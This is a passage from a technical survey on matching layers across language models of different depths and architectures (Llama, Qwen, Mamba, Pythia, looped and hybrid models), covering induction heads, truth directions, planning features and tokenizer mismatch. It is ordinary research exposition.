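| Run one of them ten times | √(90 × 0.9) = 9.0 |

Repeating one layer is worse than skipping because its error adds up ten times and never cancels. If the cosine similarity were 0.9, repeating would be better, with a distance of 3.0 compared with 9.5 for skipping. The Llama 2 result therefore fits an ensemble only if the layers share just a weak tendency. It fits equally well if the layers make different corrections with nothing in common.

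### Claims that a behaviour lives in one layer

Suppose a researcher claims that a model's refusal of harmful requests is located in layer 20, but deleting that layer has no effect on refusals. Whether this result counts against the claim depends on why the deletion had no effect.

| Reason | What it means for the claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | The behaviour is in several layers, and one of them is enough | Delete all the suspected copies together |
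| Compensation | The claim may be true despite the harmless deletion | Delete the layer while holding later contributions at their normal values |
| Small independent corrections | No single layer is responsible | Delete more and more layers and see whether the effect grows steadily |

The reason also affects what a researcher should look for in a second model. If several layers duplicate the same work, any of them is an acceptable counterpart. If later layers compensate for a deletion in one model but not in the other, deleting layers that do the same job could have different effects in the two models. If refusal is the sum of many small corrections, its counterpart is a range of layers, and a match for layer 20 alone would capture only a fraction of it.

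A deletion that is harmless on average can still affect rare behaviour. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, or about 0.025 in average loss. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by about 2.5, cutting the probability of the correct token by a factor of 12. Safety-relevant behaviour may well depend on such a small set of tokens, so a test on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether a deletion preserves that behaviour.

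Showing that deleting a layer stops the behaviour also doesn't prove much. Deleting the first layer would stop refusals, but only because it ruins all the model's predictions. Anyone claiming that refusal is located in layer 20 has to show that the model still does other things normally without that layer.

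## Computations that larger models have and smaller ones lack

A layer may have no counterpart in another model because the other model never does that layer's computation. In the earlier cases, layers were hard to match because several of them shared the same work or because their order hardly mattered. The absence can be shown mathematically for one computation, which two layers can do easily but a single layer can do only if it is very large.

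### Induction heads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores the query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B a more likely next token.

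*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as follows. For the token at position i, let j be the latest earlier position that holds the same token. The correct output is the token at position j + 1, or a blank if the token at position i has not appeared before.

In the sequence A B C A, the correct output at position 4 is B. A first-layer attention head attends from each position to the previous one and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position.

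| Position | Token | Mark after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from its own token, A, and its keys from the marks. Only position 2 has the mark A. If that match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 0.98. The value there is the token B, which the head adds to the residual stream as its prediction.

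A single layer can't work this way, because all its heads read the stream before any of them has written to it. The key at position 2 therefore depends only on the token B and its position, not on the A just before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss) early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period. The one-layer model never formed any, and its difference stayed small.

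To test whether the missing layer was the reason, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the key before it:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, the key at position 2 can include the information that the previous token is A, without an earlier layer. One-layer models then became much better at predicting later tokens. The standard one-layer model therefore lacks a way to put the previous token into the key, and adding a second layer is only one way to provide it. The altered one-layer model would also have no counterpart to a two-layer model's first layer, although both models do the same computation.

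Removing induction heads from small attention-only models confirmed that they cause most of this improvement there. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested which layer solves the task in a small trained model. Blocking the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output, while leaving their effect on the second layer intact, reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first layer's heads matter because the second layer uses their output, so comparing what each layer contributes directly to the final prediction would miss most of their role.

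### How large a single layer would have to be

Sanford and colleagues proved how large a one-layer transformer must be to solve the task. Let it have h heads, vectors of width m, and p bits of precision per number. If it solves the task for inputs of n tokens, then

h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and a precision that grows with log n.

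The proof turns the transformer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number from 1 to k. Bob wants the bit at that place in Alice's list, but only Alice may send anything. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must have at least k bits. Now write her bits into a sequence, with a symbol of Bob's before each one. Bob's symbol is "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

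0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average over all positions. The query there always comes from "?", so Alice's part of the average does not depend on which bit Bob wants. She can therefore summarise her part for each head as one average vector and one total weight. Bob adds his own part and computes the transformer's output. Alice's message takes about h × m × p bits, so if the transformer always gives the right answer, h × m × p must be at least about k.

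The theorem allows the final step at each position to be any function, so it applies however large the feed-forward network is. But it doesn't fully explain why the one-layer model of Olsson and colleagues failed. They used texts of 512 tokens, which have room for only 255 of Alice's bits. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads that each pass on 128 numbers, or 65,536 bits in total at 16 bits per number. A large enough one-layer model might therefore be able to solve the task at that length, even if training never finds the solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and colleagues (2023) had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two-layer ones.

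Two layers can also do other tasks that one layer cannot. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), no single layer of fixed size can check whether brackets are correctly nested in inputs of every length. But longer patterns do not always require more depth. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of just one.

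For models with dozens of layers, such proofs are less useful. One harder version of the task requires k lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the last. Sanford and colleagues cite a result that the number of layers must grow with log k if an unproven conjecture about parallel computation is true. For 1,000 lookups, the base-2 logarithm is only about 10. Unless the constant in the bound is large, the bound gives no reason to think a 28-layer model can't do what a 48-layer model does on ordinary text. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether the smaller model actually lacks some of the larger one's computations.

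### A shared direction for true and false

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared how Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent simple true and false statements. One set of statements had the form "x is larger than y" and another "x is smaller than y", with numbers written as words. They recorded activations at the full stop and plotted them along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

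In the 7B model, statements from two sets clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two sets. In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction for both sets. Probes trained on one kind of statement also worked better on other kinds in the larger models.

One would expect opposite directions if the model represents a feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. An example is whether the first number is larger, which makes "x is larger than y" true and "x is smaller than y" false. A probe trained on only the first set could learn that feature instead of truth, and would then get the second set exactly wrong.

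Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use these directions, which run from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. They added or subtracted the directions while a model judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as true as confidently as it would treat statements that really are true, or the reverse.

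| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negated versions | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The 13B model clearly has a direction for truth that carries over from cities to Spanish vocabulary, and it works at least as well as the 70B model's. The larger model clearly does better only when the direction comes from both kinds of number comparison. When the directions were found by logistic regression instead, a standard way to train a probe, the 70B model did much better in every case. For cities alone, the effects were 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model but 0.55 and 0.99 in the 70B model. How much seems to emerge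 with size therefore depends on the method used to find the direction.

The plots are also weak evidence that the 7B model lacks a truth direction. They show only the two directions with the most variation, and the model could represent truth along another. Each plot shows only one layer and one token position. Marks and Tegmark found that the 70B model collects information about a statement at the full stop for only some kinds of statement, so the same position may not be comparable across sizes.

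A similar progression occurs across the layers of a single model. In the 13B model, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was at first opposite to the direction for their negations, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by training probes at every layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities misclassified almost all the negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

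They explain this with two directions. One, g, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains "not", and the other, p, flips when it does. Plain statements then separate along g + p and negated ones along g − p. If g and p are at right angles, the angle between these sums depends only on their lengths:

| Lengths | Direction for plain and negated statements |
|---|---|
| p much longer than g | Nearly opposite |
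| g and p equal | At right angles |
| g much longer than p | Nearly the same |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of 32. In Llama 2 13B, the right-angled pattern also appeared at layer 12, but out of 40. The relative depths are 0.38 and 0.30, so matching by either layer number or relative depth would roughly pair these layers. A model that seems to lack the shared direction may have been measured at too early a layer.

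Later results also make it hard to attribute the difference to depth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalise better across logical forms in more capable models, but more capable models are not always deeper. Llama 3.1 8B is more capable than the older Llama 2 13B but has eight fewer layers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tested models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found weaker separation between true and false and less successful interventions in the smaller ones.

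Some limits did not change with size in the range tested. Poulis and colleagues tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and 26 to 42 layers. In all four, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In Llama 3.1 8B, even a probe trained on such statements reached an AUC of only about 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check each fact without counting.

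### Planning for a later word

More recent work has looked for computations that appear as models grow and tested them by intervention. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied whether models plan for a word before writing it. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of the word causes the model both to produce the word later and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit.

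One test has the model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so choosing "an" over "a" requires the model to take the later word into account. Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on five Qwen3 models. They used a transcoder to break the output of each feed-forward network into features that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce that output from a small number of active features. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and associated with the planned word.

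| Qwen3 model | Layers | Choice of "an" when correct | Planning features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 28 | Never | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | 36 | Sometimes, more often in the 8B | Far fewer active when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14B | 40 | More than 80% of the time | Many active in either case |

Setting the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" in cases they had gotten right. Multiplying these features by five often corrected the models' mistakes, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect on "a", which is more common and seems to be the default.

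The planning features also work partly through other features. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted them but held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. The feature for "accountant" seems to activate a second one that promotes "an", so the computation has at least two steps. A model can have one step without the other. For example, in a similar test, models smaller than 14B could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

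The 4B and 8B models therefore have the mechanism but use it unreliably. They have the same number of layers, so the difference between them must have another cause, such as width. The boosting experiment multiplies feature activations by five, which leaves zero activations at zero, so it can't show what would happen where the features are completely inactive. A transcoder for a small model may also have missed a feature that the model has.

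Longer plans were rare even in the 14B model. Hanna and Ameisen cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before starting a line of verse and wrote the line to lead up to it. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its features for one rhyme with those for another, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the line it wrote under this intervention led up to the new rhyme no better than its original line did. With the new rhyme's features still active, the model was equally likely to complete either line with that rhyme.

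*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a model's answer before the model wrote it. The probes worked better on larger models within each of four families, but this trend did not hold across families. Accurate probes alone don't show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. The probes may work better on larger models only because those models have more predictable answers or represent the prompt in more detail.

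### The same computation in smaller steps

The best-known evidence against new computations in deeper models comes from Csordás and colleagues, who fitted linear maps between the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. They argued that if the larger model used its extra layers for new computations, about 28 of its layers should be predictable from the smaller model.

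One study trained maps between the layers of a smaller and a larger model. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but layers at the same relative depth generally predicted each other best. The study concludes that the larger model is probably a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, which does the same computation in smaller steps. The maps took 80 GPU-days to train and cover only this pair of models.

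A second experiment examined whether harder problems use more of a model's depth. Csordás and colleagues reused their layer-skipping test and took layer l's effect at later tokens as its importance, e(l). The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

For a three-layer model whose layers have importances of 3, 2 and 1, from first to last, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the importances are 1, 2 and 3, it is 14/6, or about 2.3. A model that solves harder problems by adding steps in later layers should therefore have a higher score on those problems.

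The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. Each level of difficulty had 20 examples. Another experiment replaced the activations of individual tokens with an uninformative average to find the layer until which the model still needed them. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B needed the numbers for later steps until about the same layer as those for earlier steps. If the models solved the problem one step per layer or group of layers, they should have needed the numbers for later steps until a later layer.

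These results are evidence against long chains of computation within a single pass through the model, but the depth score could easily miss a short extra step. Suppose the score is 25 on easy problems, and harder ones also use a computation at layer 60 that accounts for 1% of the total importance. The score on the harder problems is then only 25.35. If a model writes out its working, a harder problem may just take more tokens without needing more depth for each one.

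Csordás and colleagues also found exceptions. Qwen3 32B combined information from earlier tokens mainly after about layer 40 of 64, later than the other models did. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems changed its use of depth only slightly. Transformers can therefore use extra depth for extra steps, but ordinary language training may do little to encourage this.

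Across 132 models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks, even after controlling for width. Larger models might do better because they take smaller, more accurate steps or because they have learned new computations, and this result fits both explanations equally well.

### How much new work a linear map can miss

The maps are good evidence that the two Qwen2.5 models have much in common at matching depths, but average error is a poor way to detect a single new computation. Suppose a map has a relative error of 0.50, so its squared error is 25% of the activation's squared length. If the larger model also has a feature that is unrelated to anything in the smaller model and accounts for another 0.5% of the squared length, the map cannot predict any of it. The squared error rises to 25.5%, and the relative error rises only to √0.255, or about 0.505.

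The increase is easier to notice if the map is accurate to begin with:

| Relative error without the new feature | With a feature of 0.5% | With a feature of 1% | With a feature of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.141 | 0.245 |
| 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.548 |

The diagonal would not change. If a layer of the larger model computes a feature that no layer of the smaller model can predict, that feature adds the same amount to the squared error of all 28 maps for that layer. The same map still has the lowest error, so the layer still appears to match the same layer of the smaller model, even though it computes something new.

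Important features can account for only a small share of the variation in a model's activations. Poulis and colleagues measured this share for the truth direction at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Statements | Share of variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|
| Facts about one city | 17.0% |
| Facts about two cities | 29.3% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% |
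| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% |

For one operation, the direction still separated correct equations from incorrect ones, although it accounted for only 1% of the variance. If a smaller model lacked it entirely, a map with an error of 0.50 would get no worse than about 0.51. The real increase would probably be smaller, because relative error compares the mistake with the whole activation, including the average that variance leaves out. On mixed text, where few tokens involve arithmetic, it would be smaller still. (With two or three operations, the direction separated the equations poorly, so those rows are less useful as examples.)

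The maps do limit how much new work the larger model can do in total. If each of its 20 extra layers added an unrelated feature with 0.5% of the squared length, and the later layers kept them all, the new features would make up 10% of the squared length by the end. An error of 0.50 would then rise to 0.59. This gradual rise should be visible in principle, but it could be hard to attribute to new computations because the error already varies between layers for other reasons.

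### Absent, compressed or undetected

When a layer of a larger model seems to have no counterpart in a smaller one, the smaller model may lack that computation, it may perform the computation in fewer layers, or the matching method may be unable to detect it. More specific tests can distinguish between these explanations, but an average error can't.

The most direct way to test whether the smaller model lacks a feature is to predict that feature by itself. If w is the feature's direction in the larger model and h is the activation there, one would fit maps from the smaller model's activations to the single number w · h instead of to all of h. In the example with a relative error of 0.50, a missing feature changes the overall error by only 0.005. The error on the feature alone would be 100% if the smaller model lacks it and close to zero if it has it. The maps should cover every layer of the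 smaller model and several token positions, since it may store the result at a different layer or position.

Interventions in the smaller model are needed to determine whether it has the feature and uses it. A linear map might predict the feature well from the smaller model's activations by combining information that the model itself never combines. It might also predict the feature poorly because the model stores it nonlinearly. A more flexible probe might find a nonlinear feature, but the probe could also be computing the feature on its own.

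| Possibility | Expected evidence in the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Absent | No layer or position predicts the feature, and the model fails tasks that need it or solves them in another way |
| Compressed | A few layers form the same intermediate results in the same order, and changing those results alters the output as in the larger model |
| Undetected | The general comparison finds no difference, but a prediction of the feature alone or an intervention does |

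If the smaller model compresses the computation of four of the larger model's layers into one layer, deleting that layer should harm performance on the relevant task about as much as deleting all four. Deleting only one of the four should usually do less harm, unless the others depend on its output.

Researchers could test whether a method can detect a new feature by adding an artificial one of known size to the larger model's recorded activations and repeating the comparison. If a feature with 0.5% of the activations' squared length doesn't visibly change the result, the method can't rule out real features of that size.

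By these standards, induction heads are absent from the standard one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained. The planning features in Qwen3 4B and 8B are present but often inactive, so a layer-by-layer comparison on ordinary text would hardly detect them. For the 7B Llama 2 model, the plots don't show whether a shared truth direction is missing or just accounts for little of the variation.

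Choosing between "a" and "an" would be a good test for the Qwen2.5 pair. If the 14B model has a feature for "accountant" before it writes the article, researchers could try to predict that feature from each of the 1.5B model's 28 layers, then add the corresponding direction to the smaller model's activations. A rise in the probability of "an" would mean the smaller model can use the planned word but doesn't form it early or strongly enough. If the smaller model represents the word but the intervention only makes "accountant" more likely, it lacks the step from the planned word to the article. The 14B model's layer that performs this step would then have no counterpart in the smaller model, even if the linear map for that layer has a low error.

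## Pythia and Mamba, and models that split text differently

Nearly all the language models compared so far were transformers, so their layers were the same kind of unit. Mamba is a language model architecture without attention, and its layers are built differently. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, with Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12.

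Wang and colleagues compared features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and it often responds to something a person can name, such as digits or website addresses. They trained one autoencoder per layer, each with 24,576 features, and recorded how strongly every feature responded to each of a million tokens of web text. They then paired each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature, from any of the 24 layers, whose responses had the highest Pearson correlation with its own.

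| Comparison | Average correlation of best pairs |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. Mamba probably had a slight advantage in the search, because its 24 autoencoders offer twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12. Pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that respond to one particular token. Features with a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

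A feature in Pythia's layer l most often matched one near Mamba's layer 2l. When Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba to Pythia instead, the early layers departed slightly from this rule. Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two, and its first seven matched Pythia's first three. The rule predicts four and six Mamba layers instead of five and seven. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of layers dominated by simple features.

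The layer of a feature's best partner is only a rough guide to where the feature belongs, because the same single-token feature can appear in several consecutive layers with almost the same correlation.

### Whether Mamba is really twice as deep

A Mamba block combines the work of a transformer layer's attention and feed-forward network. A short convolution first mixes each token with the three before it. The block then updates a running state, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao (2023) describe in *Mamba*, the state follows

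h(t) = (1 − g(t)) × h(t−1) + g(t) × x(t)

Here x(t) is the input at token t, and g(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on it. The new token replaces the state when g(t) is near 1 and leaves it almost unchanged when g(t) is near 0.

For a model of width D, a Mamba block has about 6D² parameters and a standard transformer layer has 12D². Both models have a width of 768.

| What is counted | Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M |
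|---|---|---|
| Layers, as Wang and colleagues count them | 12 | 24 |
| Parameters per layer | 7.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Parameters in all layers | 85 million | 85 million |
| Contributions to the residual stream | 24 | 24 |
| Steps that must run one after another | 12 | 24 |

The last two rows differ for Pythia because it runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia*. Mamba therefore has more sequential steps than Pythia, but two Mamba blocks equal one transformer layer when counted by parameters or contributions.

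Even the developers' own layer counts vary. In the notes published with Mamba's code, Gu and Dao list the 130M model with 24 layers and explain that two Mamba blocks correspond to one transformer layer. Another copy of the notes lists the same model with 12 layers, with an instruction to double the number. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia-160M with 13 layers, presumably counting the embedding.

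If Mamba were counted as having 12 layers, layer l in one model would match layer l in the other. Relative depth is the same either way, since l/12 equals 2l/24. The factor of two comes from how layers are counted, and the finding is that relative depth works fairly well across these two architectures.

It is unclear whether one transformer layer always corresponds to two Mamba blocks or whether each model spreads the same features over its full depth. Comparing Mamba-130M with Pythia-410M, which also has 24 layers, could distinguish these possibilities. If the two-to-one ratio is fixed, Mamba's last layer should match Pythia's layer 12, and Pythia's later layers should have no counterpart. If layers match by relative depth, Mamba's layer l should match Pythia's layer l. The "stretched out" match between the two Qwen2.5 models makes the second outcome more likely.

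Comparing Pythia with Mamba isolates architecture unusually well because both use the same tokenizer and were trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. But they differ in training settings and in ability. On LAMBADA, for example, Mamba-130M scores 44.3% and Pythia-160M scores 33.0%. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, and reached nearly the same conclusions, with slightly lower correlations.

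### One Mamba layer that does the work of two

Wang and colleagues also looked for the counterpart of induction heads in Mamba, using sequences of the form A B … A. One layer at a time, they replaced the running state with the state from a sequence in which a different token followed A. In layer 17 (counting from 0), this lowered the model's score for B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. The largest drop from any other layer was about 2.2.

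Layer 17 does most of the computation by itself. Its convolution combines A with B, and its state stores the pair and retrieves B when A appears again. A standard transformer needs an earlier layer to mark B with the previous token, but the convolution does this within layer 17, so the earlier layer has no separate counterpart in Mamba. Mixing neighbouring keys had a similar effect in the altered one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained. For this computation, one Mamba block replaces two transformer layers, whereas parameter counts suggest that two Mamba blocks correspond to one transformer layer.

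The timing also differs, because Mamba's state takes in the pair one token late, at the position after B. Replacing the input to the state at B's own position changed the score by at most 0.01, while replacing it at the next position lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8. A researcher who intervened at the same token in both models could therefore miss the effect in Mamba, even though the tokens line up.

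### Models that run the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly, with the same parameters each time. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each run of a layer a virtual layer. If a model has p layers before the loop, k layers inside it and l layers after it, and it runs the loop d times, then, as *LoopCD* (2026) sets out, it has

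p + k + l layers with their own parameters, and p + kd + l virtual layers

| Model | Layers with their own parameters | Virtual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops | 48 | 192 |
| Huginn, 16 loops | 8 | 68 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 8 | 132 |

The user can choose how many loops Huginn runs, so the relative depth of its layers isn't fixed. Virtual layer 34 is halfway through the model when it runs 16 loops but about a quarter of the way through when it runs 32.

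Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested whether a layer has the same effect each time it runs. For each virtual layer v, they estimated how a small change in its activations affects the activations at a chosen later layer t, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J(v) = average of ∂h(t)/∂h(v)

They then measured the cosine similarity between these matrices. When t was Ouro's final layer, two runs of the same layer had an average similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. When t was the end of whichever loop the layer was in, the similarity was 0.885 between runs of the same layer and 0.716 between layers at different positions in the loop. In Huginn, the corresponding matrices from two loops had a similarity of 0.9991. A reused layer therefore has much the same effect within each loop, but its effect on the final output depends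 on which loop it runs in.

Activations from different loops may also encode the same concept differently. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The concept of Italy was present in the middle of both the second and third loops, but the average Jacobian between those points did not carry it from one to the other. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, and Wang and Reid conclude that each new loop has to rebuild the concept from that prediction-like state. A linear map fitted directly to activations from the two loops might still succeed, because it would not depend on how the model computes one from the other.

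Relative depth can be a poor guide in such models. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens. In the smaller Ouro-1.4B, this pattern repeated in every loop, and each repetition resembled the pattern across a whole Llama model. If Ouro-2.6B works the same way, the middle layer of a 32-layer Llama has four plausible counterparts:

| Rule for matching Llama's layer 16 | Virtual layers of Ouro-2.6B |
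|---|---|
| Relative depth over the whole model | 96 |
| Relative depth within each loop | 24, 72, 120 and 168 |

Virtual layer 96 is the last layer of the second loop. At the ends of loops, the logit lens gives Ouro-2.6B's eventual output token for 64 to 71% of positions, compared with only 1 to 7% inside a loop. The depth-matched layer thus holds a nearly finished prediction, which one would not expect from the middle of Llama.

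Other looped models follow different patterns. Huginn's attention pattern did not resemble that of any ordinary model Blayney and colleagues considered. In an existing Llama model to which developers had added a loop, the loop repeated only the middle stages. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) used CKA to compare a recurrent model with GPT-2 Large. Steps 2 to 6 of the recurrence all matched layer 11 best, and none of the steps scored above 0.50 with any layer after the 20th. CKA scores need the usual caution, but this is a many-to-one match in the middle and no good match at the end.

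Layer order may also matter more in looped models. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer harmed a fully looped model much more than the comparison models on LAMBADA and a variable-tracking task. One possible reason is that each layer has to work with the others in every loop.

### Mixed layers and parallel streams

Hybrid models combine attention with state-space layers such as Mamba's. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes two designs. Zamba2-1.2B has 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, while Hymba-1.5B runs attention and state-space processing side by side in each of its 32 layers. Zyphra's original Zamba also reuses a single attention and feed-forward block at several depths.

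Only 6 of Zamba2's 43 layers use attention, so matching a transformer layer by depth will usually pair it with a Mamba layer. The two types of layer can move information differently. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layers spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens, including in hybrid models, while Mamba layers concentrated on nearby ones.

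Comparing activations could miss this difference because later layers carry forward what attention added to the residual stream. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) gives a condition under which part of that addition is guaranteed to remain. Suppose that whenever a block's input changes, the block's own contribution changes by at most a fraction s of that amount, with s below 1. After k such blocks, at least (1 − s)ᵏ of the change made by attention remains. With s = 0.1 and six blocks, that is 53%. A probe might therefore work on the Mamba layers after an attention layer, but an intervention on attention itself would have to target an attention layer.

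Hyper-connections change the residual stream instead. The model keeps n parallel streams, which form the rows of a table X. As *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes, each part of a layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them with another set of weights, and mixes the streams:

X′ = HX + w f(rX)

Here r, w and H hold the reading, writing and mixing weights, and f is the attention or feed-forward network. The activations of layer l are now n vectors, and it isn't obvious which of them to compare with an ordinary model's single vector.

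In a version called mHC, every row and column of H sums to 1, so mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams. Only the layers' outputs can change it, as in an ordinary residual stream. The sum is a natural choice for comparison, but it discards the differences between streams. For example, streams of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sum as two streams of (2, 2), but a layer that reads only the first stream would receive (3, 1) in one case and (2, 2) in the other.

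How much this loses depends on how a model uses its streams. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* cites earlier work on models with 120 and 360 million parameters, in which one stream held most of the interpretable features. If this were true of all models, researchers could compare only the dominant stream. But *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found little evidence of a dominant stream when fine-tuning with mHC, and the effect of disabling a stream varied with the prompt. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) removed and restored streams in a trained mHC model and found that some were redundant while others complemented each other. The right stream to compare may therefore depend on the model and even the input.

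### When two models split text differently

Wang and colleagues could pair features token by token because Pythia and Mamba split text in the same places. Suppose instead that, in the sentence "Copenhagen is cold", model A's tokenizer keeps "Copenhagen" as one token and model B's splits it into three. The numbers in brackets give the character position where each token ends.

| Position | Model A | Model B |
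|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copenhagen (10) | Cop (3) |
| 2 | is (13) | en (5) |
| 3 | cold (18) | hagen (10) |
| 4 | none | is (13) |
| 5 | none | cold (18) |

Matching by position would compare "is" in model A with "en" in model B. The early layers also compute different things. Model A can get a vector for the city from its embedding table, while model B first has to combine three pieces. Model B can do this only from the third position onwards, because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions.

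If combining the pieces takes model B two layers, its layer 2 corresponds to model A's embedding for this word. For "is" and "cold", both models start level. The right layer match then depends on the word, and a single match for all text is an average over words that need different ones. (Tokenizers could be one reason why the maps that Sudakov and colleagues learned for Gemma were less clear, but Gemma differs from the other models in many ways.)

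The last layers could also be affected, because they help predict the next token. After "is", model A might predict "cold" while a model with smaller tokens predicts only "co". The middle layers should be easier to match than the first or last layers.

Researchers can deal with the mismatch in three main ways:

| Remedy | What it compares in the example | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the final token | The vectors at "cold" | Every earlier position |
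| Average over each word | Model A's vector for "Copenhagen" and the mean of model B's three | The order of the pieces, and which of them held the information |
| Align by character offsets | The positions that end at characters 10, 13 and 18 | The positions where model B is still assembling the word |

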